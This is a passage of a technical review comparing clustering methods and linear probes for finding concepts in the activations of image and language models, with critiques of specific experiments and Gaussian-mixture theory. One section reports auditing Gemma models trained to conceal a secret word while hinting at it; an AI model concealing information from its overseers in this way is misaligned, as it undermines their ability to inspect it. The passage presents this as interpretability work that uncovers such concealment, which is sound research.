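Random division barely helped, so having more units does not by itself explain the improvement. HDBSCAN gave more coherent top images than k-means, and a panel of three vision-language models also judged its subunits better. But k-means did slightly better on SIM@1, so the evidence for HDBSCAN is not decisive. The high C-Scores for raw activations are misleading, because the C-Score is computed in the same space in which those groups were formed.

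In a smaller version of the experiment, adding UMAP before HDBSCAN lowered the C-Score from 62.7 to 54.2 but raised SIM@1 from 28.6 to 39.2. Reducing the minimum group size to 100 had a similar but smaller effect. Bağcı and colleagues call the method robust to these settings, which is fair in that every setting did much better than random division. But the choice clearly affects what the subunits are good for.

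Repeated runs of DUNE on the same data gave subunits with an average similarity of 92%, compared with 87% for the most stable SAE. The comparison favours DUNE because it has no random starting point, while each SAE run started from a different one.

Bağcı and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the subunits. They asked an image-captioning model whether an object was present, identified the subunits that supported a "yes", and set these to zero. The object disappeared from 69% of captions, and 56% of the other objects remained. Zeroing the original units instead removed the object from only 19% of captions and kept 78% of the other objects. The subunits therefore gave more control over the target object, but zeroing them also removed more of the other objects.

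### How to read a high noise rate

Bäuerle and colleagues did not analyse the inputs that HDBSCAN left out of its clusters. When Tuononen and colleagues repeated the method on ResNet-50 with the recommended settings, HDBSCAN labelled between 73% and 95% of the images as noise. On DeepRx, the range was 59% to 97%. There are at least three possible explanations for noise rates this high.

The sample may be too small, as Vielhaben and colleagues suspect theirs was. If so, adding inputs should fill in the thin regions and reduce the noise rate. On DeepRx, larger samples produced more groups, but an even larger share of the points was noise. Undersampling is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation there, although a rare concept could still need many more examples.

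The settings may also be too strict. On DeepRx too, the stability rule left out fewer samples than the leaf rule, and lowering the minimum group size also reduced the number left out. But leaving out fewer samples is not always an improvement. The settings that left out the fewest put nearly all the rest into one large group, and both DBCV and group stability were close to zero.

This points to the remaining possibility, that there are no separate groups to find. A two-dimensional UMAP plot of the DeepRx activations showed continuous paths ordered by signal quality. The plot could be distorted, but the near-zero scores did not depend on UMAP, and conventional receivers also adjust gradually as the signal gets worse. The network therefore plausibly learned a continuum, and forcing it into groups would create artificial divisions.

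Noise can be the correct label for an individual input. Tuononen and colleagues gave DeepRx signals from conditions outside its training range and checked whether they fell into existing groups. With the original method 15.6% did, compared with only two samples after they revised the normalisation and distance measure. The revision also lowered the share of familiar signals that fell into groups, from 91.8% to 79.0%.

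## What clustering has found in language models

Few studies of language models have used HDBSCAN or density peaks. Most use k-means or hierarchical clustering, which can find groups that have no sparse region between them.

### A thousand groups of words in BERT

Much of this work follows *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022). BERT is an early transformer that reads a whole sentence at once, so a word's activation reflects the words on both sides of it. Dalvi and colleagues ran 250,000 sentences of news text through it. They dropped function words such as "of" and "the", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens. They then used agglomerative clustering with Ward's rule, which at each step merges the two groups that add least to the total squared distance between points and their group's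 centroid, and stopped at 1,000 groups.

Three annotators examined 279 of the groups from the last layer, reading each word in its sentence. They found a meaningful connection in 243 (87%). Of the 174 labels they used, 152 described meaning, such as places in Germany. Nearly all the rest described spelling or word form, such as superlatives ending in "-est", and only one described syntax. Two neighbouring groups both consisted of decimal numbers, but one contained percentages and the other sums of money. The annotators judged that 142 of 187 pairs of neighbouring groups also made sense as a single larger group.

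Most groups did not match categories that linguists use. A group counted as a match if at least 90% of its tokens shared a category. Of the 1,000 groups, 30% matched a part of speech and 23% matched a capitalization pattern. No other set of categories matched more than about 10%. Merging the parts of speech into nine broad classes raised the share that matched one to 50%, so some groups were mixtures of related categories, such as singular and plural nouns. Others, such as a group of compound words, were easy to understand but had no existing label, and some made no sense to the annotators.

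One group contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also included "housekeeping" from a sentence unrelated to women, about welfare staff and benefit errors.

The 87% figure would be more informative if compared with the rate for random sets of words, because people often find a pattern when asked to look for one. Leaving out function words may help explain why only one label described syntax, since they are among the most likely to form grammatical groups.

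The annotators labelled only the last layer, so Dalvi and colleagues used automatic labels to compare it with the others. Groups based on shared strings of letters were most common at the input, partly because BERT splits some words into pieces. Groups based on grammatical categories were more common in the middle and upper layers. Groups of related words, such as terms for family members, were also more common in the lower layers, so the layers did not follow a simple progression from form to meaning.

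### Cheaper algorithms

Ward clustering needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 activations because it stores the distance between every pair. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) looked for an alternative that needs less memory. To score the resulting groups against known labels, they first fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, which should make its upper layers arrange words by those labels. They then measured the percentage of 600 groups that matched a part of speech (alignment) and the percentage of parts of speech matched by at least one group (coverage).

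| Algorithm | Tokens | Alignment | Coverage | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 450 GB |
| Leaders, then agglomerative | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 421 GB |
| k-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 14 GB |

The alignment and coverage figures are for the last layer. The Leaders algorithm goes through the data once. A point close enough to an earlier one becomes its follower, and the algorithm then replaces each leader and its followers with their average. K-means did better partly because it used more data, but on the same 245,000 tokens it still had higher alignment than agglomerative clustering (60.2%) and equal coverage.

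This is a little surprising, since k-means can only produce convex groups. Dalvi and colleagues had found that assigning new tokens to the nearest centroid worked poorly, and attributed this to irregularly shaped groups. But the newer test measures how well an algorithm recovers categories that the model has just been trained to separate. Those categories may form tidier groups than the ones in an ordinary model. The test also doesn't count meaningful groups that fall outside those categories.

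On Llama-2-7B, which had no such fine-tuning, 27.5% of the k-means groups at layer 20 matched a part of speech, and coverage was 56%. When Hawasly and colleagues removed the rarest and most common words, which halved the data, coverage fell to 29%. This kind of filtering can therefore hide structure that the model represents.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned codebook, which is a fixed number of vectors. A small network replaces each activation with the nearest of these vectors and is trained to reconstruct the original activation from it. On 500,000 tokens, this method used 2.5 GB of memory and k-means used 17.5 GB. Hierarchical clustering used 229 GB on 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets.

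They also tested whether the groups affected the model's answers. For each text, they took the last-layer activation the model used to classify it, removed the direction of the text's group, and measured the change in the model's confidence. The change depended much more on the model than on the clustering algorithm. In RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned for the tasks, the average change was between 0.47 and 0.73 on every dataset with every algorithm. In Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, which classified texts from a prompt, it was between 0.01 and 0.20. The codebook had the largest effect on Llama-2, but for RoBERTa it was k-means on two of the three datasets.

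### Groups of code tokens

Computer code is a convenient test for clustering because software can label its syntax exactly. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) used k-means to divide about 310,000 token activations from CodeBERT's last layer into 350 groups. They had first removed very common tokens, such as "int" and the semicolon, which would otherwise have produced large, uninformative groups.

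Before naming the groups, the researchers compared them with the labels from Tree-sitter, a program that identifies each token's grammatical role. At a 90% threshold, 328 of the 350 groups matched a known syntactic label. These 328 groups covered only 36 labels, half of those available, so many must have been subdivisions of the same syntactic category.

This match rate is much higher than in BERT, but that does not mean CodeBERT is better organised by syntax, because a token such as "public" has nearly the same role wherever it appears. A group of identical or similar tokens will therefore usually match a syntactic label. Sharma and colleagues make the same objection to probes on code. About a third of the groups also shared a prefix, and nearly as many shared a suffix.

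Students then labelled 500 groups by hand according to what the tokens do, before language models took over the labelling. Early prompts gave GPT-4o the tokens without the surrounding code, and it mislabelled "<" as an opening bracket where it marked a type constraint. Sharma and colleagues reduced 1,724 raw labels to 43, including one for mathematical operations such as "abs", "max", "floor" and "pow". They could not assign a clear role to 21 of the groups.

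They also edited the code without changing what it did and checked whether the groups kept the same members. Overlap ranges from 0 (no shared members) to 1 (identical membership). It was about 0.67 after they renamed variables and could fall to 0.53 after they changed the code's structure. Reordering statements was the most disruptive structural change. They describe the groups as robust, but membership clearly depended partly on names and position.

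### Density peaks in Llama and Mistral

Doimo, Serra and colleagues applied the density-peak method to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave the models 9,181 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam with 57 subjects, and clustered the prompts by the activation of their last token. The intrinsic dimension of these activations was at most 22 and below 16 in most layers. That is roughly within the limit for reliable density estimates, which they put at 15 to 20 dimensions.

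When the prompt contained only the question, the groups matched the subjects poorly, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) below 0.27. Adding five example questions with answers before the question raised the best ARI to 0.82 in Llama-3-8B, 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B. In layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, 75 of the 77 groups had more than 80% of their members from a single subject. The saddles between the density peaks also connected related subjects, such as medicine with biology and statistics with machine learning.

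Doimo and colleagues conclude that a longer, relevant prompt helps the model identify the subject earlier. A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that the prompts share so much text. The examples came from a set with only five questions per subject, so five-shot prompts on one subject would contain the same examples in different orders, which could make their activations similar. Shared examples cannot directly explain why related subjects were close, although similar vocabulary might. Using different examples for each question would better test whether the groups reflect the subject itself.

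Around the middle of the network, the number of peaks fell to between 10 and 20, and the groups no longer followed the subjects. Fine-tuning the models on the exam mainly had an effect here. In the later layers of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, four or five large groups contained over 70% of the questions, and over 90% of the questions in each group had the same answer letter. When given five examples instead of fine-tuning, the smaller models could be about as accurate, but the ARI between their groups and the answer letters stayed below 0.05. A model can therefore get the answers right without forming a dense group for each answer. In Llama-3-70B, however, the groups followed the answers both with fine-tuning and with five examples.

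Density-based clustering has worked less well on freely written text. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran HDBSCAN on activations for the sentences gpt-oss-20b wrote while working out its moves in a grid with a key and a locked door. HDBSCAN labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise, so they switched to k-means with 12 groups. Those groups matched labels for the sentences' meaning only weakly, scoring 0.131 on a measure where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

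Another option is to connect each point to its nearest neighbours and look for tightly linked communities. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that this recovered the language of prompts better than k-means or agglomerative clustering. The test used sparse autoencoder (SAE) activations from layer 0, where individual words may be enough to reveal the language.

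### Real groups and decoys

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used k-means on a larger scale. The author took about 25 million token activations from layer 20, centred them and scaled them to length 1. K-means divided a sample of one million activations into 64 groups, then split every group in two five times, giving 2,048 groups.

Even the 64 groups were often easy to name, with separate groups for adjectives, verbs, place names and drug codes. One group of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract things, but other splits were less meaningful. For example, a split in the verbs left forms of "to be" on both sides. Several of the smallest groups contained the word "in", with one for its use after verbs, one for medical text and one for the start of sentences.

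A test of whether the groups were coherent used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the judge. In each trial, the judge received two sets of 20 text snippets, with one token marked in each snippet. One set contained the 20 examples closest to the centroid of a single group, and the other contained one example from each of 20 other groups. The judge had to pick the set that came from a single group, so guessing would be right half the time. Across 500 trials it was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% when the sets came from SAE features.

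The author points out that the comparison is uneven. With 64 groups, each group had about 161,000 candidate examples, so the top 20 were roughly the best 0.01%. The SAE had 65,536 features and a smaller pool of activations, which left about 39 candidates per feature. Its top 20 therefore made up about half the candidates and included weak examples, which are often hard to interpret. Even with 2,048 groups, the top 20 would be about 0.4% of the candidates. A fair comparison would take examples from the same percentile of each ranking.

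Groups based on a single word also do well on this test. If the marked token is "in" in all 20 snippets, the judge can identify the real group from that word alone. A score of 97% therefore shows that the most typical members share something recognisable, which could be a word, a grammatical role or a topic.

The author also replaced the activation of the last token in a prompt with one that pointed towards a group's centroid, to test whether this could change what the model wrote. In one example, the prompt ended in "import java", and the centroid of a group for "org" in Java package names made the model continue with an "org" package instead. In the other, the centroid for full stops at the end of sentences made the model start a new sentence in the middle of an old one.

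Two examples can't show how often this works or whether the grouping matters. Replacing the whole activation puts the model in something close to the state it would have after reading a different token, so the activation from a single ordinary "org" token might have had the same effect. A stronger test would compare the effects of many centroids with those of individual members of the same groups and those of centroids of random sets.

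### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning descends from the Leaders algorithm. It first uses a sample of activations to set a centre and a distance threshold. It then processes activations in a stream, centring each one and scaling it to length 1. If an activation is within the threshold of an existing exemplar, it joins the region of the nearest exemplar. Otherwise, it becomes a new exemplar. The process stops when a whole batch, typically 16,384 activations, produces no new regions.

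The user sets the threshold as a percentile of the distances between pairs in the sample. At the first percentile, only about 1% of pairs are close enough for one to join the other, which gives many small regions. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the number of regions ranged from 226 at the eighth percentile to 18,674 at the 0.5th.

An exemplar is always a real activation and never moves. When Rumbelow used running averages instead, they often drifted towards the overall average and produced huge regions that absorbed most of the stream. Fixed exemplars avoid this, but they make the result depend on the order of the data. Suppose the points 0, 1 and 2 arrive with a threshold of 1. If 1 comes first, the other two join its region, but if 0 comes first, 2 is too far away and starts its own.

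The method is not density-based. It doesn't label any points as noise, and it would divide a space into regions whether the space was evenly filled or had gaps. Its regions are best thought of as a map of where activations occur, at a scale the user chooses.

### Labels that build and labels that select

Exemplar Partitioning reached an AUROC of 0.937 on AxBench at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, compared with 0.911 for the best SAE baseline. Both methods and the linear probe used the same labelled texts, but in different ways.

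| Detector | What the labelled texts do | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fit a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | Select one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| SAE with selection | Select one of 16,384 features | 0.911 |
| SAE without selection | Nothing | 0.755 |

A probe needs labels to find its direction, but Exemplar Partitioning uses them only to choose among regions it has already built. For each concept, it scores every region on the concept's 144 training texts and keeps the one that best separates the positives from the negatives. The final score comes from separate test texts, so choosing among thousands of regions doesn't inflate it.

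The last two rows, which both use SAE features, show how much selection matters. The last row uses the feature whose automatic description supplied the concept. Using labelled texts to search for the best feature instead raises the score by 0.156. The 0.937 therefore shows that some region, built without labels, detects the concept well, but not that a researcher reading all 5,796 regions would have noticed that region or given it the right name.

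The 0.937 is also the best score among ten versions that Rumbelow tested, which combined five thresholds with two ways of representing a region. The five versions that represented each region by the average of its members scored between 0.889 and 0.937, and four of them beat 0.911. Of the five that used the exemplar instead, only one beat 0.911, and the one with 5,796 regions scored only 0.832. Exemplars may be useful for building the regions, but averages describe them better. As with the probes, vocabulary could account for much of this success.

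### How much the regions keep

To measure how much information the regions keep, Rumbelow described each text only by the fraction of its tokens in each region and trained linear classifiers to predict properties such as sentiment, profession and news topic. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, classifiers using 203 regions reached 82% of the accuracy of a probe on the full activations. With 20,295 regions, this rose to 90.5%.

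These percentages understate the loss because they include the accuracy that guessing would achieve. The full probe's accuracy was 95.9%, so 90.5% of it is about 87%. If guessing is right half the time, the regions keep about 80% of the probe's improvement over guessing, and the version with 203 regions keeps about 62%.

Rumbelow also measured which regions were stable by building each set five times with the data in different orders. A region's stability is the average cosine similarity between its mean and the means of its counterparts in the other runs. One number from a single run predicts it fairly well:

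D = log₁₀(n c²),

where n is the number of members and c measures how closely they agree in direction, up to a maximum of 1. A region with 1,000 members and a c of 0.5 has a D of 2.4, while one with 10 members and a c of 0.9 has a D of only 0.9. The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68.

The 20% of regions with the highest D had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.83, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the 20% with the lowest. Researchers can therefore use D to set aside the least reliable regions without repeating the whole process. But even a similarity of 0.8 means the two directions are about 37 degrees apart, so the better regions recur only approximately.

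### Looking for a hidden word

Rumbelow applied Exemplar Partitioning to 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give clues about a secret word without saying it. For each version, she built regions from 500 conversations, using only two formatting tokens at the start of each of the model's turns. She then ran the original model on the same conversations and looked for regions that contained activations only from the trained model. To interpret a region, she listed the vocabulary words whose vectors were closest to its mean.

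In 17 of the 21 models, at least one new region had the secret word among its top four words. For "book" and "song", the closest words were related, such as "novels" and "musicians". She found nothing readable for the other two, "rock" and "salt", even in other layers.

Rumbelow used no labels to find the new regions, but she chose which one to report for each model after looking for the secret word. An investigator who did not know the word would need another way to choose. A rule limited to the two regions with the largest increase in activity found the word in 13 models. When she gave another language model the words from the top region, its guesses improved for "gold", "smile" and "moon" but got worse for "chair" and "flag". The results also depended on the layer. The word "gold" ranked first at layers 32 and 36 but below 89,000th at layer 40.

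This is good evidence that comparing regions before and after training can reveal something nobody had labelled. The comparison requires a copy of the original model and a suitable place to look.

### Words, topics and abstract concepts

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give the broadest picture of what the groups contain. They describe an activation x in region k as

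x = μ_k + W_k z + ε,

where μ_k is the region's centre, W_k contains ten directions along which its members vary, z gives the position along those directions, and ε is the remainder. They started from k-means centroids and fitted up to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations.

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", while others were broad, such as one covering several film genres. Most regions in Gemma-2-2B became narrow as their number increased, but most in Llama-3.1-8B still followed broader themes even with 32,000 regions. Differences between studies may therefore come partly from the models as well as the algorithms. Shafran and colleagues also found that related regions were often neighbours. For example, several nearby regions covered emotions, so no single region corresponded to the concept of emotion.

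Rumbelow offers an explanation for why clusters so often correspond to words and topics. If an activation is a weighted sum of features, two activations will be close when they share the features with the largest weights. In a small test, she used prompts such as "40 (blue) red", where the last colour has the strongest influence on the final token's activation. With three regions, the groups matched the last colour perfectly, and with seven smaller regions they matched the ordered pair of colours almost perfectly (ARI 0.99). No setting produced groups that matched only the weaker feature, the colour in brackets. Clustering could similarly miss an abstract concept that always appears alongside a more strongly represented word.

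A concept can emerge from clustering when the model represents it strongly enough. Rumbelow built regions from the final tokens of 1,176 harmful requests and 1,176 ordinary ones. At the best layers, 99% of the harmful requests in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and 100% in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B fell into regions with no ordinary ones. In the original Gemma model, the share never exceeded 23%. The two kinds of request came from different datasets, so wording could explain some of the separation, but k-means on counts of words and word pairs put only 27% of the harmful requests in groups with no ordinary ones.

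Even here, there was no single group for harmfulness. Gemma had 37 purely harmful regions and Llama had 91, and identifying what those regions had in common required the labels.

Researchers have also tried to group sentences by their function in a chain of reasoning. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a deliberately small SAE to sort sentence activations into types of reasoning. A small SAE encourages broad categories, but choosing its size means guessing how many kinds of reasoning the model uses.

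## Why a probe and a clustering can disagree about the same activations

A linear probe and a density-based clustering can give opposite results on the same activations and both be correct. A probe with a threshold sets a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and it works when the examples of a concept lie on one side and the other activations lie on the other. Clustering works when a sparse region separates those examples from the rest. The two methods can therefore disagree when a flat boundary separates the examples but there is no sparse region around it, or when the sparse region has a shape that no flat boundary can follow.

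### Four arrangements of points

Suppose a layer gives each input two numbers, and half the inputs have the concept.

| Arrangement | Best AUROC of a linear probe | ARI of a density-based grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Two islands: the positives fill one disc and the negatives another, with empty space between them | 1 | 1 |
| Divided strip: the inputs fill a long strip evenly, and the positives are the right half | 1 | 0 |
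| Core and ring: the positives fill a small disc and the negatives form a ring around it, with empty space between them | 0.5 | 1 |
| Filled checkerboard: the inputs fill a square evenly, and the positives are the upper-right and lower-left quarters | 0.5 | 0 |

The strip is equally dense on the halfway line and on either side of it, so a density-based method returns one group. A concept such as "longer than 100 words" could look like this, since texts come in every length.

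In the core-and-ring example, the core points score near the middle along every direction, with half the ring points above them and half below, so the AUROC is always 0.5. Accuracy can still reach nearly 75%, because a line just outside a very small core classifies all the core points and almost half the ring points correctly. A probe that also received each point's distance from the centre would make no mistakes.

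Both methods fail on the checkerboard, even though the two numbers fully determine each example's label. When both numbers are measured from the centre of the square, the sign of their product matches the label, positive or negative, of every example.

A flat boundary is more flexible in real layers, which have far more than two components. In d dimensions, it can separate almost any set of d + 1 points under any labelling. A probe on 4,096 components could therefore fit the labels of 4,000 training examples perfectly even if the labels were random, and only testing it on new examples would show the failure.

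### Readable before there is a gap

Ordinary Gaussian (normal) distributions behave in much the same way as the divided strip. Suppose the positives and negatives are equally common and follow Gaussians of the same width, with means D standard deviations apart. The best threshold is halfway between the means. *High-dimensional Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2018) gives its error rate as Φ(−D/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian below x. The accuracy is therefore Φ(D/2), and the AUROC is Φ(D/√2).

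*Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures* (Améndola, Engström and Haase, 2017) reports that the combined distribution has a single peak if and only if D is at most 2. This is because a Gaussian curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. The midpoint is D/2 standard deviations from each mean. If D is less than 2, both curves bend downwards at the midpoint, so their sum has a peak there. If D is more than 2, both bend upwards, so their sum has a dip there.

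| Distance between means, D | Best accuracy | AUROC | Peak density divided by density at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 0.76 | One peak |
| 2 | 84.1% | 0.92 | One peak |
| 3 | 93.3% | 0.98 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.998 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 99.9% | Almost 1 | 45 |

A probe is thus 84% accurate at the point where a second peak is about to appear. A clustering method that tests its peaks needs an even wider gap. With 30 neighbours and a confidence setting of Z = 1.6, which Doimo uses, the density-peak method keeps two peaks separate only if each is at least 5.4 times as dense as the saddle. In this example, that requires a D of about 4.4, where a probe is 98.6% accurate.

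Rare concepts need more distance to form a peak. When one class makes up a share α of the inputs, Améndola and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a single peak:

D ≤ 2 √(1 + |log α − log(1 − α)| / 2).

For a concept present in 1% of inputs, the right-hand side is about 3.6. A probe could therefore rank positives above negatives with an AUROC of 0.995 even if the positives formed only a shoulder on the side of a much larger group. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

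The number of density peaks can also differ from the number of classes. *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) gives an example in which five Gaussian components produce only three peaks, and a sample of 1,000 points looks like one cluster. Conversely, three equal, round Gaussians centred at the corners of a triangle can produce a fourth peak in the middle. This happens only for a narrow range of widths, but it means a dense group can be the overlap between several classes.

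### Why distances miss a gap in 1,000 dimensions

For round classes, the rule of two standard deviations holds in any number of dimensions. *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* extends it to Gaussian classes of any shape, as long as they have the same shape, by measuring the distance between the means relative to the spread. In high dimensions, however, a gap can exist and still have almost no effect on the distances between points.

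If two equally common classes in 1,000 dimensions have a variance of 1 in every direction and means 6 apart, the best probe is 99.9% accurate. The squared distance between two activations from the same class averages 2,000 (2 per dimension), with a standard deviation of about 89. For two activations from different classes, the average is 2,036, so the concept adds only 36, well under half a standard deviation. As a result, a random activation is closer to a random member of its own class than to one of the other class only about 63% of the time.

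The density at either mean is still 45 times the density at the midpoint, but hardly any activations lie near any of these three points. A typical activation is √1,000, or about 32, from its class's mean. The data therefore looks like two hollow shells of radius 32 whose centres are only 6 apart.

Doimo found a comparable shell in layer 34 of ResNet152, an image classifier. The very few images near its centre were mostly simple pictures, such as dots or blobs on plain backgrounds. Their position put them close to nearly all the other images, and one was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 of the 90,000 images.

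A probe can avoid this problem because labels let it average the examples in each class. In the 1,000-dimensional example, averaging largely cancels the random variation in the 999 irrelevant directions, so a difference-of-means probe would be about 98% accurate with only 50 labelled examples per class.

Methods without labels can also succeed here if they reduce the dimensions first. The variance is 10 along the line between the two means and 1 in every other direction, so with enough data PCA would find that line, and the two groups would be obvious along it. *Fast estimation of Gaussian mixture components via centering and singular value thresholding* (2026) analyses a related method. The separation this method needs does not grow with the number of dimensions, p, when the number of points, n, is much larger than p, but it grows in proportion to √(p/n) when p is much larger than n.

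*Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering* (2016) uses methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous to calculate how much distance between groups and how much data any method without labels needs to beat chance. Known algorithms need more than this minimum when there are many groups, starting at about ten groups when there are ten data points per dimension, for example.

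PCA helps in the example only because the concept is the largest source of variation. In a language model's activations, many other properties also cause variation, so the concept may not be the largest source.

### A group may be a combination of concepts

Suppose a layer represents three independent yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the text is in French, whether it is a question, and whether it is formal. Each concept is encoded as +1 or −1 on its own component, with a little noise, so the activations form eight tight groups at the corners of a cube. A probe can read each concept perfectly from one component, but no single group corresponds to "in French", because the French texts are split across four groups by whether they are questions and whether they are formal.

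Every group is pure with respect to French, yet the ARI between the eight groups and the French label is only 0.25. In general, if a concept divides the inputs in half and a clustering divides them into G equal groups, all of them pure, the ARI is

ARI = 2/G.

Here G is 8. A low ARI can therefore mean that the groups are finer than the label, even if they never contradict it.

The number of combinations also doubles with each concept. Ten independent concepts give 1,024 groups, so a sample of 10,000 texts would have about ten in each. With a minimum cluster size of 50, HDBSCAN could not return any of these groups as its own cluster, although a probe would have about 5,000 positives for each concept.

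There is a theoretical reason to expect this kind of mixing. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, model a text as the product of many hidden concepts z₁, z₂ and so on. They show that an activation that a model uses to predict the next token is then approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁|x), log p(z₂|x), …] + b,

where p(z₁|x) is the probability of each value of the first concept given the text x, and A and b are fixed. The result requires assumptions, including that the text leaves almost no doubt about its concepts. If it holds, every concept on which two texts differ can contribute to the distance between their activations, so a clustering sees all of them at once, while a probe can pick out the direction that matters for one.

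The concepts people find natural may also be combinations of directions. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) groups words and contexts by whether they fall on the positive or negative side of several directions. The individual directions were not interpretable, but combining them gave recognisable groups, such as verb forms that share a grammatical property. In such a case, clustering could find a concept even if nobody would have thought to train probes for its underlying directions.

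### Strong properties hide weak ones

The cube's edges were all the same length, but real concepts differ in strength. Suppose half the texts end in one word and half in another, which puts their activations 10 apart, while sentiment separates them by 4 in a perpendicular direction. Splitting the texts by word reduces the average squared distance to the centroid by 10²/4, or 25, while splitting by sentiment reduces it by only 4²/4, or 4. K-means with two groups will therefore split the texts by word. A density-based method may find all four combinations if the groups are tight, but if the spread within them fills the smaller gap, it too will separate the texts only by word. A probe trained on sentiment can still find it in both cases, because it can ignore the word direction.

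Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, produced this effect in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They gave it film reviews, each labelled positive in one prompt and negative in another, and compared its activations on the two prompts. K-means with two clusters and the leading PCA direction both recovered the reviews' sentiment well. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Both methods now separated the prompts by the added word, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%.

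In a more realistic version, the prompt included an opinion, again chosen at random, from a character called Alice. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A plot of the activations showed two main groups for Alice's opinion, each with subgroups for the sentiment, so the model still represented both. Farquhar and colleagues did not test density-based clustering, but a method that keeps a tree of groups, as HDBSCAN does, might have preserved the subgroups.

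In language models, the strong property is often the identity of the word. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) measures the share of a token's nearest neighbours that are the same word. In texts with a varied vocabulary, this share falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the final layers, which is still about a thousand times the share expected if neighbours were unrelated to the word. The influence of words also rises and falls with depth. Linear probes in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) identify tokens very accurately in the earliest layers and less accurately in the middle, then partly recover before declining again near the output.

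A researcher can run into this problem even with labels. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares truthful and hallucinated answers by the distance between their centroids, divided by the spread within each class. In several tests this ratio was highest in very early layers, where token identity dominated the centroids and the two classes overlapped heavily. The layers where probes worked best were more informative.

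### Probe accuracy and ARI, layer by layer

Doimo compared the two methods most directly, using 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 classes. At various layers of ResNet152 and a vision transformer, Doimo trained a linear probe on five-sixths of the images and tested it on the rest. Doimo also grouped the same images with the density-peak method and computed the ARI between these groups and the 300 classes, and between the groups and a broad division into animals and objects.

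In ResNet152, probe accuracy rose almost in a straight line with depth. It levelled off around layer 124 for animals and objects, and only after layer 151, almost at the output, for the 300 classes. In the clustering, most images at the input belonged to two groups, roughly light pictures and dark ones. By layer 34 these had merged into a single peak, and at layer 97 two peaks appeared that partly matched animals and objects. At layer 142, 97% of the images were still in two large groups, and the ARI with the 300 classes was about zero. Groups for individual classes then formed within about ten layers.

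| ResNet152 layer | Share of the 30 nearest neighbours in the same class | ARI with the 300 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 142 | 0.10 | About 0 |
| 145 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 148 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 151 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 153 (output) | 0.83 | 0.55–0.6 |

Neighbouring images began to share a class before separate groups formed. At layer 148, half of an image's neighbours belonged to its class, but many density peaks still combined related classes, such as different birds.

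The ARI with animals and objects reached 0.22 and then fell back to zero as the two large groups broke up. The probe's accuracy stayed at its maximum, so this fall doesn't mean that the network lost the distinction. By the formula above, 300 groups of equal size, each containing only animals or only objects, would have an ARI of only about 0.007 with the broad division.

The vision transformer changed more gradually. Probe accuracy levelled off around block 11 of 24 for animals and objects and around block 18 for the 300 classes. The ARI began to rise a few blocks earlier, at about block 7 for animals and objects and block 13 for the 300 classes. (Doimo's comparison lists 7 and 13 in the opposite order, but the detailed account of the groups supports the order given here.) These blocks mark the start of one curve and the plateau of the other, so they don't show that the groups came before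 the readable information. Doimo suggests that groups appeared earlier than in ResNet152 partly because the transformer's intrinsic dimension was lower, which makes a dip in density more likely to pass the significance test. Some of the difference between the networks may therefore come from the method's sensitivity.

Two details of the experiment limit the comparison. In ResNet152, the probe received the average of each channel, while the clustering used all the activations, so the two methods worked from different vectors. The images also came from the networks' training set, so both the clusters and the probes might match the classes less well on new photographs.

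Nearest neighbours and groups disagreed most in iGPT, a transformer trained to generate images without class labels. The ARI between its groups and the classes was essentially zero in every layer. Yet at layer 20, 35% of an image's nearest neighbours shared its class, compared with about 0.3% by chance. Most of the medium-sized groups were also over 95% animals or over 95% objects. Images of the same class were often close together in this layer, but it did not have a separate density peak for each class.

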